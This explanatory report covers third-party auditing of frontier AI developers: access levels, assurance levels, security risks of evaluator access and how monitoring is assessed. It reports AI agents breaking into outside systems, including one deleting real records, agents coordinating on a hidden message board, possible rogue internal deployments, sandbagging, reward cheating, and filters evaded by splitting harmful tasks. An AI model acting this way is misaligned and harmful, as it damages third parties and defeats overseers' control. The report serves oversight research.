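# Third-party auditing of AI developers: finding security risks, supporting internal testing, and building a market of independent auditors

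## What a third-party AI audit is and who carries it out

A third-party AI audit is a check of an AI developer's safety and security claims by an independent organisation with access to non-public information. Audits mainly concern frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that build general-purpose AI models at or near the state of the art. These companies already describe their own models' properties and risks in system cards, which often accompany a new model. Some also produce risk reports, which set out the dangers their models pose and the safeguards against them.

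An outsider can learn from such documents what the developer concluded. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that much else usually stays hidden, including the precise conditions of a test and whether anyone softened or withheld a bad result. Publishing more would help only up to a point. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the relevant information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. An auditor can read the confidential material and report publicly on whether it supports the developer's conclusion.

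METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, assessed the risks from AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the four companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. If a company said this about its own redactions, readers would have to trust the company.

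### Audits, evaluations, red teaming and certificates

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as both verifying a developer's particular claims, such as how much computing power it used in training, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. If auditors only verified claims, a developer could pass very easily by claiming almost nothing.

An evaluation is narrower than an audit and tests what a model or system can do or tends to do. Red teaming means trying to make a system fail or misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. Both can supply evidence for an audit, and developers do both themselves. In certification, an authorised body confirms that an organisation meets a written standard such as ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security. Public institutes carry out government testing. They have tested models before release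 under voluntary agreements and usually publish little about the results.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, illustrates the differences. An evaluation might measure how long a software task the model can complete, as METR had already done for several earlier Claude models. In a red-teaming exercise, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and METR reported several new vulnerabilities on 26 March. Two weeks earlier, METR had published something much closer to an audit, a review of Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. That review examined the developer's case for safety. A government institute would have run its own tests on the model, for example on cyberattacks. An ISO 27001 certificate would cover how Anthropic manages information security, and would be the same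 whichever model the company had just released.

Reviews of this kind can draw on much more than the published text. For a similar review in 2025, Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal materials, answered its questions in writing and let it interview key employees. These reviews also have gaps. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assessed whether Anthropic had provided adequate evidence for its major claims, but not whether Anthropic was right to leave the underlying non-public evidence out of the report.

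Whether any of this counts as an "audit" depends on how strictly one defines the word. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, a scale for how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, and count METR's 2025 review among the first audits at the lowest level. Yet they write that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, does not exist yet. METR itself has been wary of the label. A statement from its website, reproduced in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, describes its early work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as a pilot of "informal pre-deployment evaluation procedures".

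Auditors in other industries also classify checks by who carries them out. In a first-party check, an organisation examines itself. In a second-party check, the examiner has a stake in the relationship, typically as a customer examining a supplier, such as a bank testing a model before buying it. In a third-party check, the examiner has no such stake. The safety assessments that OpenAI and Anthropic made of each other's systems in 2025 don't fit any of these categories well, because a competitor is not a customer but still has an interest in the outcome.

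Hiring an outside organisation does not always produce a third-party audit. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, includes "supplementation" among the uses of outside assessors. In this role, assessors may design a specialised test or add capacity during a busy period, with little attention to whether the developer's safety claims are true. This work is useful, but it is effectively extra staffing for a first-party check.

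### Models, systems and companies

The same finding can mean different things depending on what the auditor examined. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI written with Google's support, distinguishes the model from the system. A model is the trained neural network, including its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. A system is that model connected to a user interface, sources of data and safety filters. One model can therefore be part of many systems with different risks. An auditor who examines the whole company also looks at the staff, computers and rules around its systems, including whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and what happens after an alarm.

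An emergent security risk is a weakness that arises from a combination of models, tools, agents or updates and that tests of the individual parts miss. Brundage and colleagues mention a case in which someone splits a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces and spreads them over several accounts. Researchers first demonstrated this, and others later found it in real use. A tester who judges the model's answers one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them.

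How much an auditor can find out also depends on access, which the field divides into three levels:

- With black-box access the auditor sends inputs to a model and reads the outputs, much as a customer does.
- Grey-box access adds a partial view of the inside, for instance the model's chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering) or the probabilities it assigns to possible next words.
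- White-box access, in the broad sense that Hurel and colleagues use, extends to the weights, the architecture, the training data and the development records.

Brundage and colleagues instead put training data, source code, logs and company documents into a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. The distinction has some practical value because an auditor could have access to a model's weights and still know nothing about how the company supervises it.

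### How developers test their own models

Internal testing begins while a model is still in training. The developer saves snapshots of the model, called checkpoints, and tests them to track how its abilities and behaviour change. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers typically assess serious risks in two stages. They first run a capability assessment to determine whether the model has crossed a threshold linked to severe harm, such as substantial help with developing a biological weapon. If it has, they add safeguards and run a mitigation assessment to determine how well those safeguards work and whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release.

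Meanwhile the company may already be using the model internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that some of the most severe risks of losing control over a model may arise during this internal deployment, often long before release. Apollo's example is a misaligned model, one whose aims differ from those its developers intended, that tries to corrupt its successor. At this stage the developer relies on monitoring as well as tests. The launch candidate, the last version before launch, then goes through its own round of testing.

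After release, the developer watches for misuse and for failures that did not show up in testing. It also keeps changing the product, for example by training the model further, making it cheaper to run or changing how several copies of it work together. Any of these changes can make earlier test results out of date.

Outside testers have mostly been brought in late in a model's development. Apollo Research writes that until recently external evaluations often took place on the final checkpoint shortly before release, and Brundage and colleagues found that access rarely began more than a few weeks before launch. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates. The assessors included METR, Apollo Research, the testing firm Pattern Labs and the government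 institutes of the United States and Britain. For the later GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of deception, offensive cybersecurity and other risks to supplement its internal ones. These accounts can all be true, because a checkpoint may be earlier than the launch candidate and still reach outside testers with little time left to act on their findings.

### Who does the work

The organisations in this field are small and specialised, and most do evaluations or reviews more often than work that meets the full definition of an audit. METR measures AI agents' ability to carry out substantial tasks and reviews companies' risk reports. Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, studies how models behave and develops methods for overseeing them. SecureBio, also a non-profit, assesses biological risks.

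Among the companies, Irregular focuses on cybersecurity evaluations. Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's researchers will analyse OpenAI's models during training runs. That work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it is closer to supplementation than to an audit, although Goodfire will also publish its findings. Larger assurance and consulting firms have also begun to take part. Accenture, a consultancy, is working with Anthropic as an evaluator, and Schellman certifies companies against standards for information security and AI management.

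The most important government bodies are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The UK institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. The US center tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, and its mandate has focused on national security since 2025. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, promotes and researches auditing but performs no audits. *Frontier AI Auditing*'s lead author, Brundage, works there.

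### The state of practice at the end of 2025

That paper contains the fullest survey of the field and covers work up to December 2025. It should be read with some care because its 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who stand to benefit from more auditing, and because they relied on their own experience where they found no published source. However, the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, had already said much the same on two points in August 2025: few organisations could carry out rigorous assessments, and technical standards were lacking.

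Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. Even in the arrangements with the most access that the team knew of, testers worked through the developer's API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model. They also received a few non-public documents, some chains of thought, model versions with fewer safety restrictions, one staff interview and the company's private assurances on specific points. They rarely if ever saw training data or a model's internal workings.

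Evaluators also rarely had more than a few weeks, and often had only days. They lost some of that time to software faults and tight request limits. A provider under heavy load might also switch to a weaker version of the model without telling them, leaving them unsure which version they had tested.

Each assessment covered a system at one point in time, and companies frequently updated their systems without giving outsiders a new chance to test them. The assessments also dealt mainly with models. The authors knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture. By contrast, they describe conventional security auditing as mature and already used by some leading developers. Specialised security checks, such as testing how well a developer protects its model weights against theft, were much less developed.

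Each arrangement had its own confidential contract, so regulators and the public normally could not see what the developer had allowed the evaluator to examine or publish. Participation was voluntary and varied among developers. Google DeepMind often mentioned outside testers without naming them, and the authors knew of no third-party testing of Chinese systems before release. They estimated that the whole specialised workforce, including government institutes, was probably only a few hundred people.

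Some outside evaluators gained deeper access to AI developers in the autumn of 2026. Pressure on developers to admit outsiders had grown after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, that summer. In October Anthropic gave a METR team access close to that of its own employees. The team had six people, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assignment, these embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer, can see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. This is much more access than Brundage and colleagues had found a year earlier.

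The change has reached only two companies so far, and at OpenAI it takes the form of pilots. Transluce's pilot will last six weeks (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*) and Apollo Research's will last four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Individual agreements still set the terms. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers describe OpenAI's programme as much narrower than the access its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet.

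## Choosing what to audit and how much certainty is needed

Before an audit starts, the auditor and the developer must agree on the claim to check, the kind of risk it concerns, the part of the company to examine and how certain the conclusion needs to be. An auditor is unlikely to find much outside that scope. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed the message board the agents had used. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the researchers' agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how this behaviour arose during training. OpenAI's own analysis found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model responsible, but the outside researchers had no mandate to check that finding.

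### Stating the claim

A useful claim is one that evidence could prove wrong. "Our models are secure" is too vague to test. "Customers cannot get our current model to write working code that exploits a software flaw" names a model, a group of users and a result that would count as failure, so an auditor can look for a counterexample.

Broad concerns need to be broken into narrower questions before they are audited. For the risk that people lose control of AI systems, METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes three separate analyses. The first examines a developer's internal incidents and whether training may be hiding evidence of worse misalignment. The second assesses whether the developer's internal agents could do serious harm undetected, and the third measures how much automation is speeding up the growth of AI capabilities inside the company.

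An audit can check whether a developer follows its own rules, whether those rules are good enough, or both. An Illinois law, SB 315, will require large developers to commission audits of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* contrasts this with a draft federal bill, under which auditors would also judge whether a company's measures are adequate against catastrophic risks. A company could pass the Illinois audit by following a weak framework. But adequacy is harder to audit, because the auditor must decide how much protection is enough and the field has few agreed standards.

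Finally, the claim may be about today's risks or about the developer's readiness for later ones. Buck, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses this choice in notes on third-party risk assessment on the forum LessWrong. He expects current risks to remain minor until shortly before they become severe, so a series of clean audits might give little warning. Auditing readiness avoids that problem but requires much more contentious assumptions about future AI.

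### Picking the risk

Brundage and colleagues propose that audits cover at least four categories of risk:

- Intentional misuse, in which people use an AI system to cause harm, for example through cyberattacks, fraud or the development of weapons.
- Unintended system behaviour, in which a system does something that its developers and users did not want, such as permanently deleting critical files. The category includes loss of control.
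- Information security, which covers the theft of model weights, research or customer data, and sabotage of the AI systems themselves.
- Emergent social phenomena, which arise from the interaction between people and AI. Examples are emotional dependence on a chatbot and AI-induced psychosis.

Three of these categories relate to security. Information security does so directly, and it is the only category the paper rates as fully included in company policies, the California and New York laws on frontier AI, and the EU's code of practice. Misuse is a security matter when someone uses a model to attack other people's computers. Unintended behaviour is one when an agent breaks into a system without anyone asking it to, as happened at Hugging Face. The social category mostly concerns users' wellbeing.

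The choice of what to audit affects what the auditor does. In a misuse audit, the auditor plays a malicious customer. In an audit of unintended behaviour, the auditor gives the system ordinary work and watches for actions nobody requested. In an information security audit, the auditor attacks the company's defences.

Brundage and colleagues compared their list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI. The list covered every incident that involved a frontier system and did very significant harm. The incidents it didn't cover, such as those with self-driving cars, failed to meet one or both of those conditions. This result is encouraging, but the test is fairly weak because the database can't include thefts that nobody noticed or catastrophes that haven't happened yet.

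Others worry that audits will focus too much on catastrophes. According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), a September paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil-liberties group, notes that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights. Brundage and colleagues' list is broader than the California and New York laws, which leave out the social category. But it has no separate category for discrimination, and it deliberately excludes slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

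### Picking the unit

An auditor can examine a model, a system or the whole company. Brundage and colleagues consider the company the most important level because a correct finding about one part can lead to a wrong conclusion about the whole. They call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

Portfolio blindness means auditing the most visible system and assuming that the others are similar. Developers run many models, including unreleased versions, versions for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor might find that the main chatbot is well controlled and never learn of an internal coding agent with access to the company's servers and hardly any monitoring. Even checkpoints from one training run can differ a great deal. MINT Lab describes an experiment in which Apollo Research further trained several checkpoints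 of OpenAI's o3, taken from a run without safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late checkpoint sided with the grader against the developer's preferences 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier one.

Configuration drift happens when the developer changes the software around a model, so the audit no longer describes the product. Suppose an auditor tests a model that can only answer questions, and a month later the developer lets it browse the web and run code. The weights are the same, but the model can now do much more damage. Loosening a filter or sending some users' requests to a different model could also make the audit outdated.

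Safe parts can also combine into something unsafe, as when someone splits a harmful task across several accounts. An agent program could do this automatically, giving a model that refuses to plan a cyberattack one harmless-looking step at a time. Judging a model in isolation can also overstate risk, because a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk behind strong controls.

The last error is to mistake strong product security for strong security overall. A developer may protect its public API well, with logins, usage limits and abuse monitoring, but leave the servers that store its model weights exposed. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without those protections. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier companies have already had intellectual property from their AI research stolen.

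To avoid these errors, they want lead auditors to examine computing hardware and governance as well as models and systems. Gaps in a company's records of its computing use might point to an undisclosed training run. Interviews with staff can show whether people cut corners despite good written policies.

METR's Frontier Risk Report shows why the wider view is valuable. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it was plausible that the companies' internal agents had the ability and a motive to set up a small "rogue deployment", in which agents keep operating without any person knowing. Tests of released products could not have established this, because these agents were working inside the companies.

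A narrower audit is still useful if its conclusions are limited to what the auditors examined. Brundage and colleagues accept audits of single components, but want the report to list the assumptions a reader would have to make to apply the findings to the whole company.

### Picking the assurance level

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) apply to unfavorable conclusions as well as favorable ones, so an auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor. The scale draws on other industries, where auditors offer "limited" or "reasonable" assurance, and on the distinction between error and fraud in financial auditing. Auditors at the two lower levels look mainly for honest mistakes and negligence. At the two higher levels, they also try to detect deliberate deception.

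The table shows the scale as Brundage and colleagues describe it. The safety case that appears at AAL-2 is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | What can still go undetected | Readiness (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several model versions; chains of thought; safety filters the auditor can switch off; a few internal documents; written statements from the company | Private tests of dangerous capabilities; limited red teaming; document review; interviews with key staff | Abilities that take sophisticated methods to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment | Feasible already |
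| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs and training data; safety cases; records of computing use, decisions and past incidents; staff from several departments | Repeating some of the developer's tests; extensive red teaming; checking that the tested model matches the deployed one; comparing decisions with policy | Problems in areas outside the sample; hidden training runs; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
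| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; any system, process or decision; all relevant staff | Continuous automated monitoring; study of the models' internal workings; review of major decisions as they happen | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring; compromised hardware suppliers | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 with significant investment |
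| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access to the organisation; tamper-evident logs; physical facilities at short notice | Several independent audit teams; hardware checks; unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers | Completely new ways of evading checks; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 with significant investment |

Audits that provide more confidence cost more. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. Audits at the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They envisage using AAL-4 when the stakes are very high, such as when checking whether the United States and China were keeping to an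 agreement on AI safety.

Even AAL-2 is ambitious. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes the scope at that level and above as, to its authors' knowledge, the broadest in the existing literature. Governments have not settled how much auditing is enough. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California's governor asked a group of experts to recommend, by November, whether the state should set standards for an adequate AI audit.

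Auditors could also grade developers in a way that punishes secrecy. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes four ratings, the lowest of which means that the auditor had too little access to judge. If the developer gives adequate access but the system falls short of baseline industry expectations, it gets the second-lowest rating. The worst-rated stage of the system's life cycle determines the overall rating, so a developer cannot make up for withholding access at one stage by granting it at others.

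This gives developers a reason to cooperate, but the rating then reflects both how safe a system is and how open its developer has been. Buck gives the example of AI Lab Watch, a project that rates AI developers. It at first scored Google poorly on security because the company had disclosed little, and some Google DeepMind staff said this made the ratings less credible. The AALs keep confidence separate from safety, but Brundage and colleagues still want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification.

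### Assessments since January 2026

Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become feasible by early to mid-2026 if the field invested in standard methods and in ways to protect developers' intellectual property. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 not yet feasible. No audit published since appears to claim a level on their scale, though several assessments match parts of it.

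One of these took place at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to examine the company's system for monitoring AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. This access is deeper than AAL-1 requires, but three weeks spent on one monitoring system is far short of AAL-2. The researchers had also not verified OpenAI's statement that it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards.

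METR's Frontier Risk Report had a much wider scope and involved four companies, but its assessment window was only a month. Apollo Research's four-month pilot at OpenAI would be long enough for AAL-2.

AVERI mostly leaves auditing to others, but Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* mentioned plans for pilot audits. In August, AVERI took part in what Google DeepMind (2026) calls the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. Google could not see AVERI's test questions, and AVERI could not see the weights of the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. This reduces the worry that a developer has trained its model on the test. But the evaluation covered only one small model, and MINT Lab notes that the participants could not inspect all the code and published no safety score.

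Readers would learn more about these assessments from separate ratings for time, access and breadth than from a single level. The scale's levels are defined as if all three increase together, but outside evaluators have so far tended to get a lot of one and little of another.

### A claim about cyberattacks at two levels

Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards block help with cyberattacks. The auditor first needs to make this claim more precise, because "help" could mean explaining a well-known technique or writing a working attack, and the safeguards might cover only the public chatbot or every product. The auditor and developer agree on the claim that users of the public chatbot and API cannot get working code for attacking real software.

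An AAL-1 audit might take three weeks. The auditor sends a private set of harmful requests through the API, once with the safety filters off and once with them on. The run without filters shows whether the model can fulfill the requests. If it can't, a clean result with the filters on is little evidence that the safeguards work. Red-teamers then look for wordings that get past the filters. The auditor also reads an overview of the safeguards and interviews a few key staff, largely trusting their account of how the safeguards work.

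Suppose the auditor sends 300 requests with the filters on and none succeeds. If those requests were a random sample of real attempts, the auditor could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of attempts succeed, because a 1% success rate would produce 300 straight failures only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But even 1% may be too high, because an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so the true risk could be higher.

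An auditor could report that it found no way past the safeguards in three weeks of testing through the API. A more skilled team might still find one. Customers might be using a different configuration from the one tested, or an attacker might split the work across several accounts. The developer could also have withheld an embarrassing internal result, and the auditor would probably not know.

An AAL-2 audit would take months and address several of these doubts. The auditor would read the full safety case and check most or all of it. They could repeat a sample of the developer's cybersecurity tests to see whether the company had reported only the favourable ones. They would remove the safeguards to see how much each contributes, and look for signs that the model was sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly during tests. They would also compare statistical patterns in the outputs of the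 tested and deployed models to help determine whether the models were the same.

The auditor would also look at how the company behaves. It could check sampled logs and records of past incidents to see whether the safeguards had stopped real attackers. Release checklists, decision records and interviews with security, policy and product staff might reveal that a manager had approved a launch despite a failed test.

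Even then, the auditor would be assuming that the samples were representative and that the company was not actively deceiving anyone. The auditor could miss a version with weaker safeguards that the company built for one customer and never disclosed. Because the claim concerns misuse of the public products, neither audit would show how well the company protects its weights from thieves, who could run the model without any safeguards.

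### Producing evidence and weighing it

Both audits in this example involve attacking the safeguards and then judging what the results mean. Buck calls these two jobs "fact generation" and "evidence analysis". He argues that they are very different and that it isn't obvious any one organisation should do both, and he names *Frontier AI Auditing* among the widely cited papers that conflate them.

Buck sees little use in having the security testers work at the organisation that makes the overall assessment, partly because someone who is good at breaking into computer systems may not be good at judging a company's overall risk. He also suspects that, during the most dangerous period of AI development, outsiders will need to produce only a small share of the relevant facts, with the developer reporting the rest. An analyst would then work several steps away from any particular test.

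Some existing work divides along these lines. Buck classes METR's and the UK AI Security Institute's tests of dangerous capabilities as fact generation and METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report as evidence analysis. METR's Frontier Risk Report did both. An essay published by Redwood Research is a clear case of analysis alone. It examines whether alignment assessments are as reliable as Anthropic and METR assume when drawing conclusions about risk. It argues that neither current capability evaluations nor auditing games, exercises in which investigators look for a problem deliberately planted in a model, strongly support that assumption.

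Brundage and colleagues' proposal allows such a division. From AAL-2 upwards, a lead auditor could hire specialists in fields such as security or biosafety, coordinate their work and take responsibility for the conclusion. Organisations could also form a consortium. The double-blind pilot divided the work similarly on a small scale. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, MLCommons, an industry group that builds AI benchmarks, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute supplied the confidential prompts. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, provided the technical system, and AVERI graded the answers in its own run.

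A consortium solves the skills problem fairly well, but there is still disagreement about how many of the facts should come from outsiders. At AAL-2, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to rely mainly on evidence they gather directly, while Buck expects most of the facts to come from the developer. Buck's approach would need fewer outside testers, who are scarce, but it depends more on the developer reporting fully and honestly. Repeating a random sample of the developer's tests would be a reasonable compromise, because the developer would not know in advance which results the auditor would check.

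Testing and analysis can't be completely separate. An analyst who hears that 300 attacks failed needs to know how skilled the attackers were, how long they had and which safeguards were switched on, so someone on the analyst's team has to understand the testing well enough to ask.

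## Giving auditors access and running tests safely

An auditor needs access to a developer's models and records to repeat the developer's tests or question their results. Someone could use this access to steal the developer's secrets, and a model under test could harm people outside the audit. The danger to outsiders became obvious in the summer of 2026, when four developers learned that their models had broken into real organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests.

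### Why deeper access matters

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need to see much more than a model's outputs. Hurel and colleagues summarise their main objections to black-box testing: auditors can try only a limited number of inputs, their own assumptions influence which ones they try, and explanations based on outputs alone may get the causes wrong.

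Suppose a model appears to refuse fifty requests for harmful code, but a separate filter is blocking them because it reacts to a few words. An auditor with black-box access might conclude that the model itself recognises dangerous requests. An attacker could get past the filter by avoiding those words. An auditor who can switch off the filter would quickly discover the problem.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box tests run on the actual system, so they show how it behaves in practice, and they work on models of any design. Black-box access also carries fewer risks than deeper access. The paper does not settle when an auditor needs deeper access.

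Auditors may need more than a model's stated reasoning to explain why it misbehaved. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation, as it had often said in its chain of thought. On 9 September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

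Anthropic had changed its view partly because of resampling experiments. Its researchers took the record of an incident, edited the evidence the model saw at a chosen point, and ran the model again from there to see whether it acted differently. When they made it clearer that the environment was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue the task.

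The experiments also weakened a reassuring finding from July. An internal research model had stopped its attack after concluding that its target was real, and Anthropic had cautiously interpreted this as a sign that newer models behave better. When researchers reran the model from points in the record of that run, it usually kept attacking.

This is good evidence for deeper access, although it comes from a developer studying itself. Anthropic could already read the chain of thought in July, which is more than black-box access provides, and still got the explanation wrong. But an auditor could make most of the correction without holding the weights, by doing the same resampling, if the developer supplied the full records and let the auditor rerun the same model version with edited text. Anthropic also studied the models' internal workings, which would need white-box access, but describes that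 evidence as weak.

Access to internal documents can expose problems too. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report in March and noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment, which checks for unintended aims and conduct, had missed. METR also warned that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the assessment's results.

### How access can expose a developer's secrets

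Developers still have good reasons to be careful about what they share. Hurel and colleagues set out the risks in an "Access–Risk Matrix", published in May 2026. They developed it through a RUSI taskforce that held three workshops and drew on 39 experts, including staff of AI developers and evaluators. Google supported the project and has an interest in how serious these risks appear, because it is one of the companies that decide how much access to give. The paper states that it does not necessarily represent Google's views.

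The paper's summary lists six types of access, covering a model's answers, its internal workings, its settings, its training and evaluation data, the tools connected to it, and the computers that run it. The matrix has eight rows because it separates reading a model's internals from changing them, and training data from evaluation results.

The authors compare each type of access with seven categories of security risk:

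- Model theft: someone obtains a working copy, either by taking the weights or by training a replica on the model's answers.
- Capability reconstruction: someone learns enough about how the developer built the model to make a similar one.
- Model manipulation: someone alters the model, for example by removing its safety controls.
- Safety bypass: someone gets around the controls without altering the model.
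- Accidental exposure: sensitive information leaks through a mistake.
- Credential compromise: someone obtains an evaluator's login details.
- Access persistence: access continues after the authorised period and someone exploits it.

An eighth column covers weaponisation, the use of a model to cause real-world harm, as a possible outcome of the other risks.

Each rating is low, medium or high. A high rating means the access is a primary route for the threat and an attack would be significantly harder without it. Permission to change a model's internals is the most dangerous type of access overall. Ordinary querying is among the least dangerous, but it still gets a high rating for safety bypass.

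Model theft by someone who can read a model's internals has one of the high ratings. An evaluator studying the weights could copy them, or an intruder could do so through the evaluator's account. The most direct protection is to let the evaluator analyse the weights inside a secure enclave, a protected computing environment from which nobody can export them. Watermarking the model's outputs, another listed control, is more useful for tracing someone who has trained a replica on the model's answers and would do little against this kind of theft.

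Access persistence through the model's environment, which includes its tools and network connections, also has a high rating. Someone could hide a backdoor into the developer's systems in a tool connected to an AI agent and keep using the backdoor after the evaluation ends.

The table shows the controls that Hurel and colleagues recommend for these two risks, and who is responsible for them.

| Risk | Technical controls (developer) | Procedural controls (developer and evaluator) | Contractual controls (developer and evaluator) |
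|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Secure enclaves; environments that block exports; systems that keep data confidential while the model runs; output watermarking | Access limited to the evaluation's scope; logging and review of sessions; rules for storing transcripts; limits on API access; security screening of staff | Protection of intellectual property; destruction of data |
| Access persistence | Login credentials that expire automatically | Regular checks of who has access; checklists for ending it | A fixed end date; termination procedures; identification of dormant accounts |

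The controls for access persistence work better against forgotten accounts than against a compromised tool, which may contain a backdoor that still works after passwords expire. The checklist for ending access should therefore include inspecting or removing every tool connected for the evaluation.

Across all the risks, the developer is responsible for the technical controls and shares nearly all the others with the evaluator. No control is the evaluator's alone. Making the developer responsible for the technical controls makes sense because it runs the systems, but where responsibility is shared, each side may assume that the other has checked something. One shared control, a security assessment of evaluators before they get access, could also be a heavy burden for small organisations.

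The authors present their ratings as indicative, based on research, public incidents and expert opinion. Some of the threats are hypothetical, and many of the real cases the authors cite did not involve evaluators. One cited case, the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA model, did involve outside researchers. Meta had distributed the model to approved researchers, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on a public file-sharing network.

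The matrix also leaves out misbehaviour by the model itself. It covers harm that people cause deliberately or by mistake, and its category for accidents concerns leaks of the developer's information. A developer could therefore apply every control in the matrix and still run a test in which its model attacks an unrelated company.

### Tests that reached real organisations

This had already happened by the time the matrix appeared. The models were taking part in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. The Israeli firm Irregular built the test environments. The developers had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks so that the tests would measure what the models could do.

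| Disclosed in 2026 | Developer | Models | What they broke into |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model | Systems of three organisations |
| 4 August | OpenAI | Not named | A real website |
| 5 August | Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | A third-party service |
| 9 September | Anthropic | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Third-party systems |
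| September | Google | Gemini | Three company systems |

The environments had live internet access that they were not supposed to have. In its own cases, Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Anthropic's prompts stated that the models had no internet access, and neither company knew this was untrue. The prompts in all four of Anthropic's incidents also did not specify which systems the model could attack.

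Irregular made another mistake in at least one scenario. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the firm's engineers invented a name for the target company without realising that it matched a real web domain. They normally check for such overlaps, but this domain was little known and they missed it. Several models then attacked the real site. In Anthropic's version of this incident, Opus 4.7 obtained login details and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. The September report adds that the model deleted records.

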